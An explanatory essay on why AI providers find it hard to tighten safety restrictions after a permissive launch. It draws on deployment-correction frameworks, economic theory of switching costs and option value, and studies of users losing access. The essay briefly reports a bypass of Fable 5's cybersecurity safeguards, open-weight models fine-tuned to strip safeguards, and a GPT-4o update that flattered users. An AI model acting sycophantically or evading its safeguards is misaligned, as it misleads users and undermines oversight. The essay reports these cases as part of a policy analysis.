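# Why safety restrictions are hard to tighten once AI systems ship permissively

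## What it means to tighten a restriction after release

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. People use these models through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use them. The company sets rules on who may use a model, for what and how much, and it can change those rules while people are using it. A permissive release makes a system available with few such restrictions. Tightening means adding or strengthening a restriction on a system people already use, and loosening means removing or narrowing one.

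In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its ChatGPT app, then restored it within days after what OpenAI (2026) later called clear feedback from some of its paying subscribers. Anthropic instead started with a restriction and later loosened it. It launched a new model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026 with a block on almost all biology questions, then narrowed the block in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) puts the resulting drop in diverted biology requests at about 85%.

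### The claim

The claim under test is that adding a restriction after release is worse than launching with it. Suppose a provider can block a certain kind of request either at launch or six months later. Blocking at launch deprives users of the value of six months of harmless use (V). Waiting preserves V, but the unrestricted model may enable some harm in those months (H). Waiting also means removing something people have come to rely on, and the resulting disruption (R) covers broken software, relearned habits, lost customers and perhaps a public fight. Waiting is the worse choice when R + H is greater than V.

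Most of the available evidence is about R. A reader can accept that R is large and still favour a permissive launch, because V may be larger. The main drawback of a strict launch is false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic knew that its biology block would frustrate legitimate users and accepted this because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. R also depends on the odds of a reversal, in which the provider withdraws or softens a tightening after announcing or applying it, leaving nobody protected after everyone has gone through the dispute.

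Stricter terms on a new model are a borderline case of tightening. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all customer traffic on models of that class. A business that disliked the rule could stay on an older model, so nobody lost anything at first. If the provider later retires the older models, the new terms apply to everyone, and the two changes together are a tightening.

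### Where restrictions sit, and how fast each can change

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to limit a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. A provider can restrict particular users, frequency of use, capabilities or use cases, and finally shut the model down. In practice, providers apply these limits in six places, some of which can be changed much faster than others.

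A provider can restore an earlier version of a model in about a day, but training new behaviour into it takes longer. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, late on a Sunday night. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. They could do this because a previous version existed, whereas new behaviour needs a new round of training and testing. OpenAI had shipped only five major updates of that kind to GPT-4o in about a year.

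**Safety classifiers and routing.** A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges risky. The provider may then refuse the request or send it to a less capable model. A provider can switch on a broad classifier quickly if it already has one, but a precise one takes weeks. After Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The narrower biology classifier took several weeks of rewriting rules, consulting experts and retraining. A hurried tightening will therefore probably be crude, and its false positives will give users more to complain about.

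Routing rules are settings on the provider's servers, so they are quick to change and hard for users to see. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the app could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Routing is less convenient through an API. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current version, API customers must configure the fallback themselves.

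A provider can rewrite its usage policy quickly, but enforcing the new terms takes longer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a ban on high-stakes applications works only if the provider knows who its customers are and what they are building. Existing contracts can cause further delay, for instance if the provider has promised a minimum level of service, so O'Brien and colleagues advise writing exceptions into those contracts beforehand.

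Identity and age checks are slow to build, but a provider that has already verified its users can admit or exclude a person at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to vetted partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Trusted access, meaning fewer restrictions for users whose identity or purpose the provider has checked, also depends on verification, and Anthropic now runs verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Age is harder to establish across a mass market. OpenAI has turned to predicting whether users are under 18, and by January 2026 had rolled this out in most countries it serves.

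**Rate limits.** A rate limit caps how much a user may use a service in a given time. A provider can change it overnight because it is only a number. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented case close to this subject. A company raises its hourly cap because users ask for it. Startups build autonomous agents that need the higher cap, and the public adopts them. Hostile groups then use the same kind of agent to destabilise a small country's government. The company follows its emergency procedures and restores the old cap for several months, exempting emergency services and energy firms on a list it drew up earlier. The scenario leaves out what happens to the startups in those months, which matters most for R.

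**Retirement.** A provider can withdraw a model within hours. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Simon Willison, a software developer running a script that called the model every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026). Providers ordinarily choose to retire models more slowly, usually after deprecation, an announcement that the provider will withdraw a feature or model, often with a date. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and promised to keep the model available through the API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

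All of this assumes that the provider runs the model on computers it controls. That assumption fails for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release, from monitoring and rate limits to revoking access and discontinuing the model, and argues that the developer loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy. The developer can still take the files down, but other people may have stored or reposted them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The developer can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to adopt it. People can also train the safeguards out of a downloaded model, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), they have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically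 for this purpose.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This concession carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases open models itself. They add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. That reduces the number of people who could exploit an open frontier model, but the developer still cannot recall it. The claim that restrictions are hard to tighten after release therefore hardly needs testing for open weights, and the remaining question is whether it holds for models that a provider hosts.

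### Safety restrictions, commercial limits and retirements

Providers take access away for several reasons, and accounts of user anger often don't distinguish between them. Safety restrictions aim to stop harmful use or output, commercial limits ration computing capacity or raise revenue, and retirements withdraw old models so that the company can focus on newer ones. One announcement can combine these reasons. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic explained the new classifiers and also told subscribers that it would remove the model from their plans two weeks later, because it could not predict demand and might lack the capacity.

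Much of the evidence about how users react to losing access comes from commercial limits and retirements. Some of it also applies to safety restrictions, because a developer whose program stops working has to make the same repairs whatever the provider's motive was.

Retiring a model affects everyone who used it, a rate limit mostly affects heavy users, and a safety classifier affects a few professions most. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which suggests that fewer people would complain, though a biologist among them may have lost most of what made the model useful. Users can often pay to get past a commercial limit, and a retired model usually has a successor. A researcher stopped by a safety block may have neither option, short of trusted access or another company's model.

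A provider's willingness to back down may also depend on what it gives up. Cancelling a price rise loses it revenue, and bringing back an old model uses its computing power. When it lifts a safety restriction, much of the potential harm falls on people who do not know about the decision and cannot complain about it. This suggests that safety restrictions should be easier to reverse under pressure than commercial ones. But a company that has publicly called a capability dangerous will find it awkward to release it a week later, and one acting under a government order may be unable to lift the restriction. It is hard to say in general which consideration matters more.

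Comparing the GPT-4o and Fable 5 episodes makes a poor test because OpenAI was retiring a model, while Anthropic was relaxing a safety restriction. OpenAI may also have had a safety motive in addition to the ordinary reasons for retiring a model. Wu notes that the company had named lower emotional reliance among users as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o.

### Who relies on a model

Individual users can lose routines, learned skills and, for some, a conversational style they had grown attached to. Subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their creative work elsewhere and that they preferred the model's warmth. These losses are real but hard to measure, and they vary greatly from person to person.

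Even a modest restriction can break products that businesses have built on an API. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a provider shortens the amount of text a model can take in at once, every prompt over the new limit in a customer's software stops working. They add that in certain industries a full shutdown could cause loss of life or serious economic damage. Fable 5's customers went without the model for 19 days in June 2026, and McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned companies not to expect a simple return to business as usual, because the safeguards and access terms had changed. Providers sometimes make allowance for this dependence. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can keep using selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their workflows.

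The provider also relies on the revenue. Customers who have to rebuild anyway may rebuild on a competitor's model, so a competitor that ignores the same risk gains from the provider's caution. After the June suspension, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear that a similar order would cost it billions, and that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries. Large fixed obligations make lost revenue more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic also had $131 billion in hand, enough to survive a few weeks' interruption but perhaps not a lasting loss of customers.

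O'Brien and colleagues expected dependence on a model to worsen over time as more people adopt it and put it to more sensitive uses. They expected customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to resist restrictions as a result. They contrasted this with two early withdrawals. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many users had come to depend on either.

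### The selection problem

The press reports backlashes but mostly misses quiet tightenings. Within eleven days of GPT-4o's removal, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) had covered the model's return, Goldman's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) the anger over automatic routing, and Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025) the chief executive's admission of failure. By contrast, the retirement of three GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026 appears as a short list on OpenAI's help page, and a researcher looking for a case to study would be unlikely to choose it.

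Companies do not describe some changes in detail, even on a help page. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes were not detailed enough. That update did not tighten a restriction, but a small classifier adjustment that did could also go unannounced, and nobody would write about it if users did not notice.

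Studies of a backlash have the same problem. Wu analysed 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o, which is a sensible way to learn what people in the movement wanted but cannot show what share of users minded. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is also limited, because the company had already made a newer model the default, and it does not measure how strongly the remaining users felt.

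A count of reversals in the news is biased in both directions. It leaves out quiet successes, which makes tightening look harder than it is. It also leaves out restrictions that providers may have dropped before announcing them because they expected trouble. Those cases leave no public trace, and omitting them makes tightening look easier. Deprecation schedules and complete release notes are better sources because they list changes whether or not anyone objected, but they also omit restrictions that a company considered and abandoned.

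## Theory: why taking access away costs more than never granting it

News coverage gives a skewed picture of which tightenings succeed, so it helps to have some idea of what to expect before looking at cases. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why losing something is worse for people than never having had it. They were writing about consumer goods, coffee mugs, pensions and forests, and not all of their reasoning carries over to AI models. Some of their theories suggest that users will suffer while the provider does as it likes, and others that the provider will back down.

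### Switching costs and lock-in

A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time and learned skill by moving to another product or version. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) starts from products that buyers see as identical. The products differ for a buyer who has already bought one, because changing supplier means learning a new product, going through another transaction or giving up a reward for repeat purchases.

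Suppose a software firm is choosing between two language models that would both meet its needs. It picks one, writes prompts around that model's habits, tests the output and trains its staff. If the provider then blocks a type of request that the firm's product needs, the firm has to pay for that work again with another model. Had the block existed at launch, the firm would have picked the other model and paid only once. Removing access therefore costs the firm more than never granting it, even if everyone involved is rational and nobody is upset.

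Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep users or providers in an arrangement they would not choose if they were starting over. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) also considers network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as other people adopt it or build things that work with it. Restricting a widely used model can therefore disrupt people who never dealt with the provider, such as the customers of a firm whose product runs on the model.

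Skills can decay too. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position*, largely through scenarios, that heavy reliance on AI leaves people less able to work without it. If they are right, a programmer who loses a coding assistant after two years may be slower than one who never had it, and worse off than before they started using it.

Farrell and Klemperer, however, mostly use switching costs to explain how sellers profit from captive customers, which complicates the claim under test. In what they call "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, firms offer low introductory prices and then charge more once buyers find it hard to leave. A safety restriction, like a price rise, leaves some existing customers worse off. By the same logic, a provider should find it easier to impose one on people who depend on the model than on newcomers who can walk away. Tightening would then harm users without losing the provider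 much business.

That power has limits. Farrell and Klemperer note that lock-in is "seldom absolute", and that a seller who must charge old and new customers the same price cannot exploit the old ones without putting off the new. A safety classifier usually applies to both groups, so a provider that tightens it in a growing market also loses potential new customers. This should deter a large firm with many existing customers less than a small one that is trying to grow.

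### Loss aversion and the reference point

Switching costs would matter even to a perfectly rational user, whereas loss aversion is a psychological tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, built it into a theory of consumer choice in which people judge options as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For AI, that reference point is the level of access people treat as normal. A biologist who has never been able to ask a model about viruses sees permission to do so as a possible gain. One who has asked such questions for a year sees losing that permission as a loss, even though both end up with the same access.

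Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an experiment that isolates this difference. The experimenters gave one group of students coffee mugs and asked at what prices they would sell them. Another group received no mugs and chose between a mug and the money at each price. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or cash, yet the median owner wanted $7.12 and the median chooser $3.12.

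In a related experiment, students given a pen did not rate pens as more attractive than other students did. But 56% of them kept the pen when offered chocolate bars instead, while only 24% of the other students chose a pen over the chocolate. Ownership seems to have made the pen harder to give up without making it more attractive. If access to a model works the same way, asking users how much they like a feature will underestimate how strongly they react to losing it.

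Kahneman and colleagues also report a survey of Californian electricity customers, whose situation is closer to that of people using an online service. Some households had a much more reliable supply than others, and the researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable power preferred what they had, and under 6% would accept the other group's service for a 30% lower rate. The customers with unreliable power were almost as likely to prefer what they had, and under 6% would pay 30% more for the better service. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that this group may have learned to cope with outages, but that would also be a reason to expect people to adjust to an AI system that launches with strict limits.

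*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss aversion coefficient of 1.955, so losses weighed about twice as much as equal gains. It is less clear that this ratio applies to companies. Kahneman and colleagues expect loss aversion mainly in people who bought something to use, and much less in people who bought it to resell. A business that buys API access to make a product is in between, and its losses are probably better described as switching costs.

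Reference points also depend on what people expect and feel entitled to. In a telephone survey in Toronto and Vancouver, 71% of respondents thought it unfair for a car dealer to start charging $200 above list price during a shortage, but only 42% objected when the dealer ended a $200 discount, although the buyer paid $200 more in both cases. A provider that describes broad access as temporary might therefore face less anger when it withdraws that access, provided users believed the description. Users may also come to see the stricter terms as normal, and loss aversion alone gives no reason to expect them to stay resentful after that.

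### Reactance, exit and voice

People may also resent a restriction because somebody has imposed it on them. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who believe they are free to do something become motivated to restore that freedom when someone threatens it. The reaction is stronger when the freedom is more important to them, and the forbidden option tends to become more attractive. Because the theory applies to freedoms people already thought they had, it predicts much less reaction to a limit that was there from the start.

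*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) draws on reactance to study the removal of GPT-4o. Lai reviews earlier research which found that mandatory interface changes can provoke stress, hostile comments and calls to quit, and that users adapt better to changes they can opt into. But providers can rarely make a safety restriction optional, because the people it is meant to stop would decline it.

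Reactance can fade. People may accept a restriction that looks permanent because resisting it seems pointless. If so, reversing a restriction after a protest has a downside beyond losing that restriction, because users who have seen one protest succeed have more reason to try again.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how dissatisfied customers can either leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. If leaving is easy, the customers who care most about quality may go first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. If leaving is hard, more of them stay and protest. This partly answers the objection that a provider can do what it likes to locked-in users, since users who can't easily leave have strong reasons to fight. In the platform studies Lai reviews, collective protest was more likely when a company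 acted unilaterally, offered few ways to object and had users who would find it hard to leave. Someone whom a strict launch turned away has much less reason to protest and will probably use something else.

A provider can still ignore protests if it expects to lose no revenue, and Hirschman thought that voice works better when backed by some threat of exit. Complete lock-in would therefore leave users angry but with little influence. Protests should be most effective when users could leave with some effort, which is roughly the position of a business that could switch to another company's model in a few weeks.

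### Concentrated losers and diffuse winners

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Campaigning takes time and money, and everyone in a group benefits from the result whether or not they helped, so members of a large group are tempted to leave the work to others.

Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) examines how Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's governments tried to cut social spending. A cut imposes definite losses on identifiable recipients for small and uncertain gains to everybody else. The programmes had also helped create their own defenders, because recipients had formed organisations and planned their lives around the payments. A government that had never introduced the benefit would not have faced these defenders.

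A safety restriction distributes its gains and losses in much the same way. If a new classifier blocks a startup's main product, the founder knows what happened and who to blame. Most of the people the classifier protects don't know about it and won't campaign to keep it.

Olson's argument implies that most of the resistance will come from businesses and professional groups, because an ordinary chatbot user loses too little to organise. But posting under a hashtag takes almost no effort, so organising may be easier now than it was in 1965. Pierson also described how governments got some cuts through by making changes hard to notice, setting groups of recipients against one another, or compensating those most able to resist. A provider can likewise adjust a classifier without announcing it or exempt verified professionals. The people who benefit from safety sometimes have a powerful representative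 too, as Anthropic found when the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma of timing. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to decide which controls it needs. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that controlling it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken, rather than forbidding everything new.

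Some AI controls get easier to apply with time, which weakens the second half of the dilemma. The age-prediction system that OpenAI rolled out more than three years after launching ChatGPT did not exist at launch. Adoption makes a restriction socially harder to impose, but better tools may make it technically easier, so tightening does not necessarily get harder overall.

Economists had already formalised a similar problem. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can sometimes be a reason to restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who treats the forest's uncertain future value as if it were simply the average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner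 is not averse to risk.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of an owner who can clear a forest for farming now, or keep it for one period and learn how valuable it is. If the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it yields a total of 320, against 140 from clearing it at that point. If not, keeping it yields only 60, and clearing it still yields 140. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case, but one who clears the forest immediately can't act on the information. Quasi-option value is how much more the owner can expect to gain by waiting and then choosing than by committing now to the better of the two options.

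Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out formally. In simplified notation, let B₀ be the second-period benefit if the owner keeps the forest and B₁ the benefit if the owner clears it, both of them uncertain at the start. An owner who will know the answer before choosing expects E[max(B₀, B₁)], the average of the better outcome in each case. One who chooses on today's averages expects only max(E[B₀], E[B₁]), and the option value is the difference:

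E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]) ≥ 0

It cannot be negative, because someone with the information can always ignore it and make the same choice as before.

A permissive release resembles clearing the forest because a provider can usually loosen a strict release easily but has more difficulty tightening a permissive one. The comparison is imperfect because providers can still tighten access to hosted models, though with some difficulty. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) consider a firm that can shed capital later at a cost, and conclude that the prospect of learning still favours holding back. They also defend this result against earlier claims that it often fails when investment is a matter of degree, which is relevant here because providers can choose intermediate levels of access.

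A provider still need not always launch with strict limits. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that a large enough immediate benefit can still justify an irreversible step. They also distinguish independent learning, which can happen without the project, from dependent learning, which requires the project to go ahead. Biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether a site holds oil. If only development can supply the information, the case for some development is stronger, although a small trial may be enough.

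AI providers learn in both ways. Testers can look for dangerous capabilities before the public gets access, and providers can learn a good deal about real use from a few vetted customers. Some problems may appear only when millions of people use a system in ways no tester thought of. If so, a provider that launches with strict limits will avoid any such harm but won't learn whether it would have occurred.

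### A two-period model

In this example, a provider chooses permissive or strict access in each of two periods. The numbers are invented and there is no discounting. Permissive access produces benefits of 100 per period, and strict access produces 60. There is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case permissive access also does 300 of harm per period. Loosening access is free, and tightening it costs K. K is the disruption cost R from the earlier comparison of R + H with V, except that the provider incurs it only if it tightens access.

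If the provider starts permissively, its expected first-period result is 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40. It then learns whether the system is dangerous. If the system is safe, access stays permissive and yields 100. If it is dangerous, tightening access yields 60 − K and leaving access open yields 100 − 300 = −200, so tightening is worthwhile whenever K is below 260. The expected total is then 40 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (60 − K) = 132 − 0.2K.

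A strict start yields 60 in the first period. If the provider can detect the danger under strict access, it loosens a safe system and keeps a dangerous one restricted, for a total of 60 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 152. If only permissive use reveals the danger, the provider learns nothing about it in the first period. Opening up then has an expected value of 40, less than the 60 from staying strict, so the provider stays strict and ends with 120.

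| Strategy | First period | Second period, safe | Second period, dangerous | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive first, tighten if dangerous | 40 | 100 | 60 − K | 132 − 0.2K |
| Permissive throughout | 40 | 100 | −200 | 80 |
| Strict first, danger detectable | 60 | 100 | 60 | 152 |
| Strict throughout, danger undetectable | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The strict start is better if strict access reveals the danger, even when tightening is free. If strict access reveals nothing, the permissive start is better as long as K is below 60, because the information from the first period is worth more than the expected harm of obtaining it. The simple inequality between R + H and V omits the value of that information.

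Most real cases will fall in between. Let q be the probability that a strict first period settles whether the system is dangerous. The strict start is then worth 120 + 32q, and it beats the permissive start when q exceeds 0.375 − K/160. That threshold is 37.5% if tightening causes no loss (K = 0) and about 19% if K is 30. A provider that expects to lose a lot by tightening later can therefore justify a strict launch even if it doubts that it will learn much from one.

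The results also depend heavily on how likely danger is. If that probability is 10% and strict access is fully informative, the permissive start is worth 166 − 0.1K and the strict start 156, so the permissive start is better when K is below 100. At 5%, it is better whatever K is. People who agree about how hard tightening will be can therefore still disagree about the launch because they estimate the risk differently.

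Now suppose the provider bears only 100 of the 300 in harm, instead of all of it, and strangers bear the rest. The provider still receives all the benefits and bears all of K. Leaving a dangerous system open now gives it 100 − 100 = 0, and tightening gives it 60 − K, so it tightens only when K is below 60. When K is between 60 and 260, the provider leaves a harmful system open although tightening would be better for everyone taken together.

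The same provider also prefers to launch permissively. By its own accounting, a permissive start is worth at least 160 and an informative strict start only 152. With the strangers' losses included, the permissive start is worth at most 132, and only 80 if K is above 60 and the provider never tightens. A high K does little to discourage a permissive launch, since the provider can avoid K by leaving the system open. More liability would change both decisions. In this model, the largest K at which the provider will tighten rises by one unit for each additional unit of harm it has to bear.

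Users may also bear part of K, and the provider may then tighten too readily. A company that would lose few customers might tighten for a small safety gain and leave thousands of developers to repair their software. Switching-cost theory gives some reason to expect this when users have no alternative.

### Competition between providers

A provider that restricts access alone may lose users to rivals. Suppose two providers have each already opened a dangerous system to users, and each bears 100 units of the harm its own system causes. A provider that restricts access loses 40 units from the disruption. If only one does so, it also loses customers worth 30 units to the other.

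If both tighten, each ends the period with 60 − 40 = 20. If neither does, each gets 0. A provider that tightens alone gets −10, while its rival gets 30. So each does better by leaving its system open, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that made both tighten would leave each better off than if neither did. The customers who move may also take their harmful requests with them, in which case tightening alone prevents less harm than it appears to.

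Competition also matters at launch. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, finds that firms charge less in an early period than later because they are competing for market share that will be valuable afterwards. Generous permissions could serve the same purpose as a low price. A strict launch may also be hard to undo, because customers who settle on a rival's model would face switching costs if they left it. Loosening restrictions six months later would not automatically bring them back, so the theoretical model's assumption that loosening is free probably makes a strict launch look better than it is.

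The argument from competition is weaker when customers can't easily switch providers. The same switching costs that make a restriction painful for existing users also discourage them from leaving over it, so the loss of 30 might be only 5. New customers can choose more freely, but Klemperer's buyers look ahead and are wary of a seller that will have reason to raise prices later. Buyers of AI services might also be wary of permissions they expect to lose. Some businesses may also prefer a provider with stricter safeguards. Competition makes tightening harder mainly when rivals offer a close substitute, customers can switch quickly and the restriction affects work they care about.

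### What theory leaves open

There are good theoretical reasons to think K is above zero, but theory alone cannot determine its size. Loss aversion allows a rough estimate of one part of K. In the model, tightening takes away benefits worth 40 per period. If users feel that loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, the extra weight adds roughly 40 to K for as long as they remember the old terms. That is below the threshold of 60, but rebuilding software or losing customers could easily push the total above it. It is also debatable whether a provider should count users' annoyance at the same rate as money.

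A provider may also decide against tightening access if it expects protest to force a reversal. Suppose it pays K to tighten but then, with probability r, restores permissive access for the whole second period. Tightening a dangerous system is then worthwhile only if K is below 260 × (1 − r). If r is 0.5, the limit falls from 260 to 130, or from 60 to 30 for a provider that bears only 100 of the harm.

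K will also vary between restrictions. It will be higher where customers' software relies on behaviour that the provider never promised, and it could stay small where customers can switch to another model without rewriting much. Tightening after a year might cost a provider several times as much as tightening in the first week, or hardly any more.

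## Experiments and natural experiments on losing access

A direct way to estimate K, the cost of tightening, would be to give people an AI system, take it away, and compare them with similar people who never had it. Researchers ran a similar experiment in a Turkish high school. Most other evidence covers only part of the question, such as how much money people want to give something up, whether they will agree to work without it, or what they did when a government cut off their access.

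### Why owners ask for more than buyers offer

The experiment with mug owners and choosers was part of a larger series, with more than 700 participants, that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) report in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. They first had 44 Cornell students trade tokens that the experimenters would buy back for a fixed sum, which differed from student to student. Trading went almost exactly as theory predicts, so the students evidently understood the rules. The experimenters then gave coffee mugs to half the students and let the class trade those. If owning a mug did not change how much people valued it, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but only one to four did in each of four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that.

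Repeating the market did not close the gap, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Bluffing is also unlikely, because the gap persisted in another experiment where a random draw set the price and nobody could influence it. Owners still wanted $5.75, while buyers would pay $2.25.

In the mug experiments by Kahneman and colleagues, students became reluctant to sell their mugs almost as soon as they received them. People may therefore come to treat access to an AI model as theirs long before they have built anything on it. Kahneman and colleagues also expected owners to show little reluctance to sell when they could easily get a perfect substitute for less. A user whose chatbot has close rivals may mind losing it less than the mug experiments suggest.

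Economists disagree about what causes the gap. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect"*, suspected that participants had misunderstood the unusual procedures used to elicit their true prices. When they controlled for this, the gap for mugs disappeared, and Plott and Zeiler (2011) wrote that changing the procedures could make it appear or disappear. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate the 2005 result and failed. A separate reassessment of the 2005 paper confirmed that the gap vanishes for mugs under those procedures, but found that it persists for lotteries. Its size evidently depends on the good and on how the experimenter asks, so the usual ratio of about two is only a guess when applied to AI.

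### What users want in exchange for giving up AI

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked American AI users whether they would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and all similar tools for one month in return for money. Each person accepted or refused one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The samples, 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, resembled the US population in age, gender and ethnicity.

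Brynjolfsson and colleagues modelled the probability that a user accepts an offer of p dollars as Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The median valuation is exp(−α/β), the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer, up to the $500 limit.

The mean payment users required to give up every AI tool for a month rose from $98 in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. The median rose from $3.39 to $11.48, though the paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27. The 2026 mean is probably too low, because 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation ignores any value above that amount. Even so, it is almost eleven times the median, which implies that a minority of users account for most of the value, close to the pattern Olson described.

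Frequency of use was the best predictor of a high valuation. Regular users' median valuation was $36.90 higher than infrequent users'. Using AI for work added $9.10 and having access to a paid subscription only $2.90, so a provider that looks at who pays may misjudge who would suffer most from losing access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People who used several tools also did not value access more than people who used one, which may mean that the average user can easily replace one tool with another.

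Estimates of AI's total value to users have risen quickly, partly because more people use it. Collis and Brynjolfsson's first published figure was $97 billion a year, which *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes as $98 a month for 82 million users. The later paper's figure for 2025 is $116 billion, entirely because of a higher user count. The estimate for March 2026 is $172 billion. *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's page tracking these surveys, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

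These figures have two drawbacks as estimates of K. The question was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they stand to lose something. It also covered all AI tools, whereas a provider can restrict only its own. For typical users with access to other chatbots, the valuation is probably well above what they would lose if one provider restricted its tools. The survey has no data on what people who had never used AI would pay to start, so it can't separate the usefulness of the tools from the extra pain of losing them.

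### Developers who declined to work without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, accidentally came closer to testing what people will actually accept. In early 2025 it paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects, and found that they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025 it started a second trial with newer tools, involving 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one.

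Participants had to do about half of their work without AI, and a growing share of developers were unwilling to do that. METR (2026) calls this the main reason the trial's results are unreliable. Among the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. A third developer compared the old way of working to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

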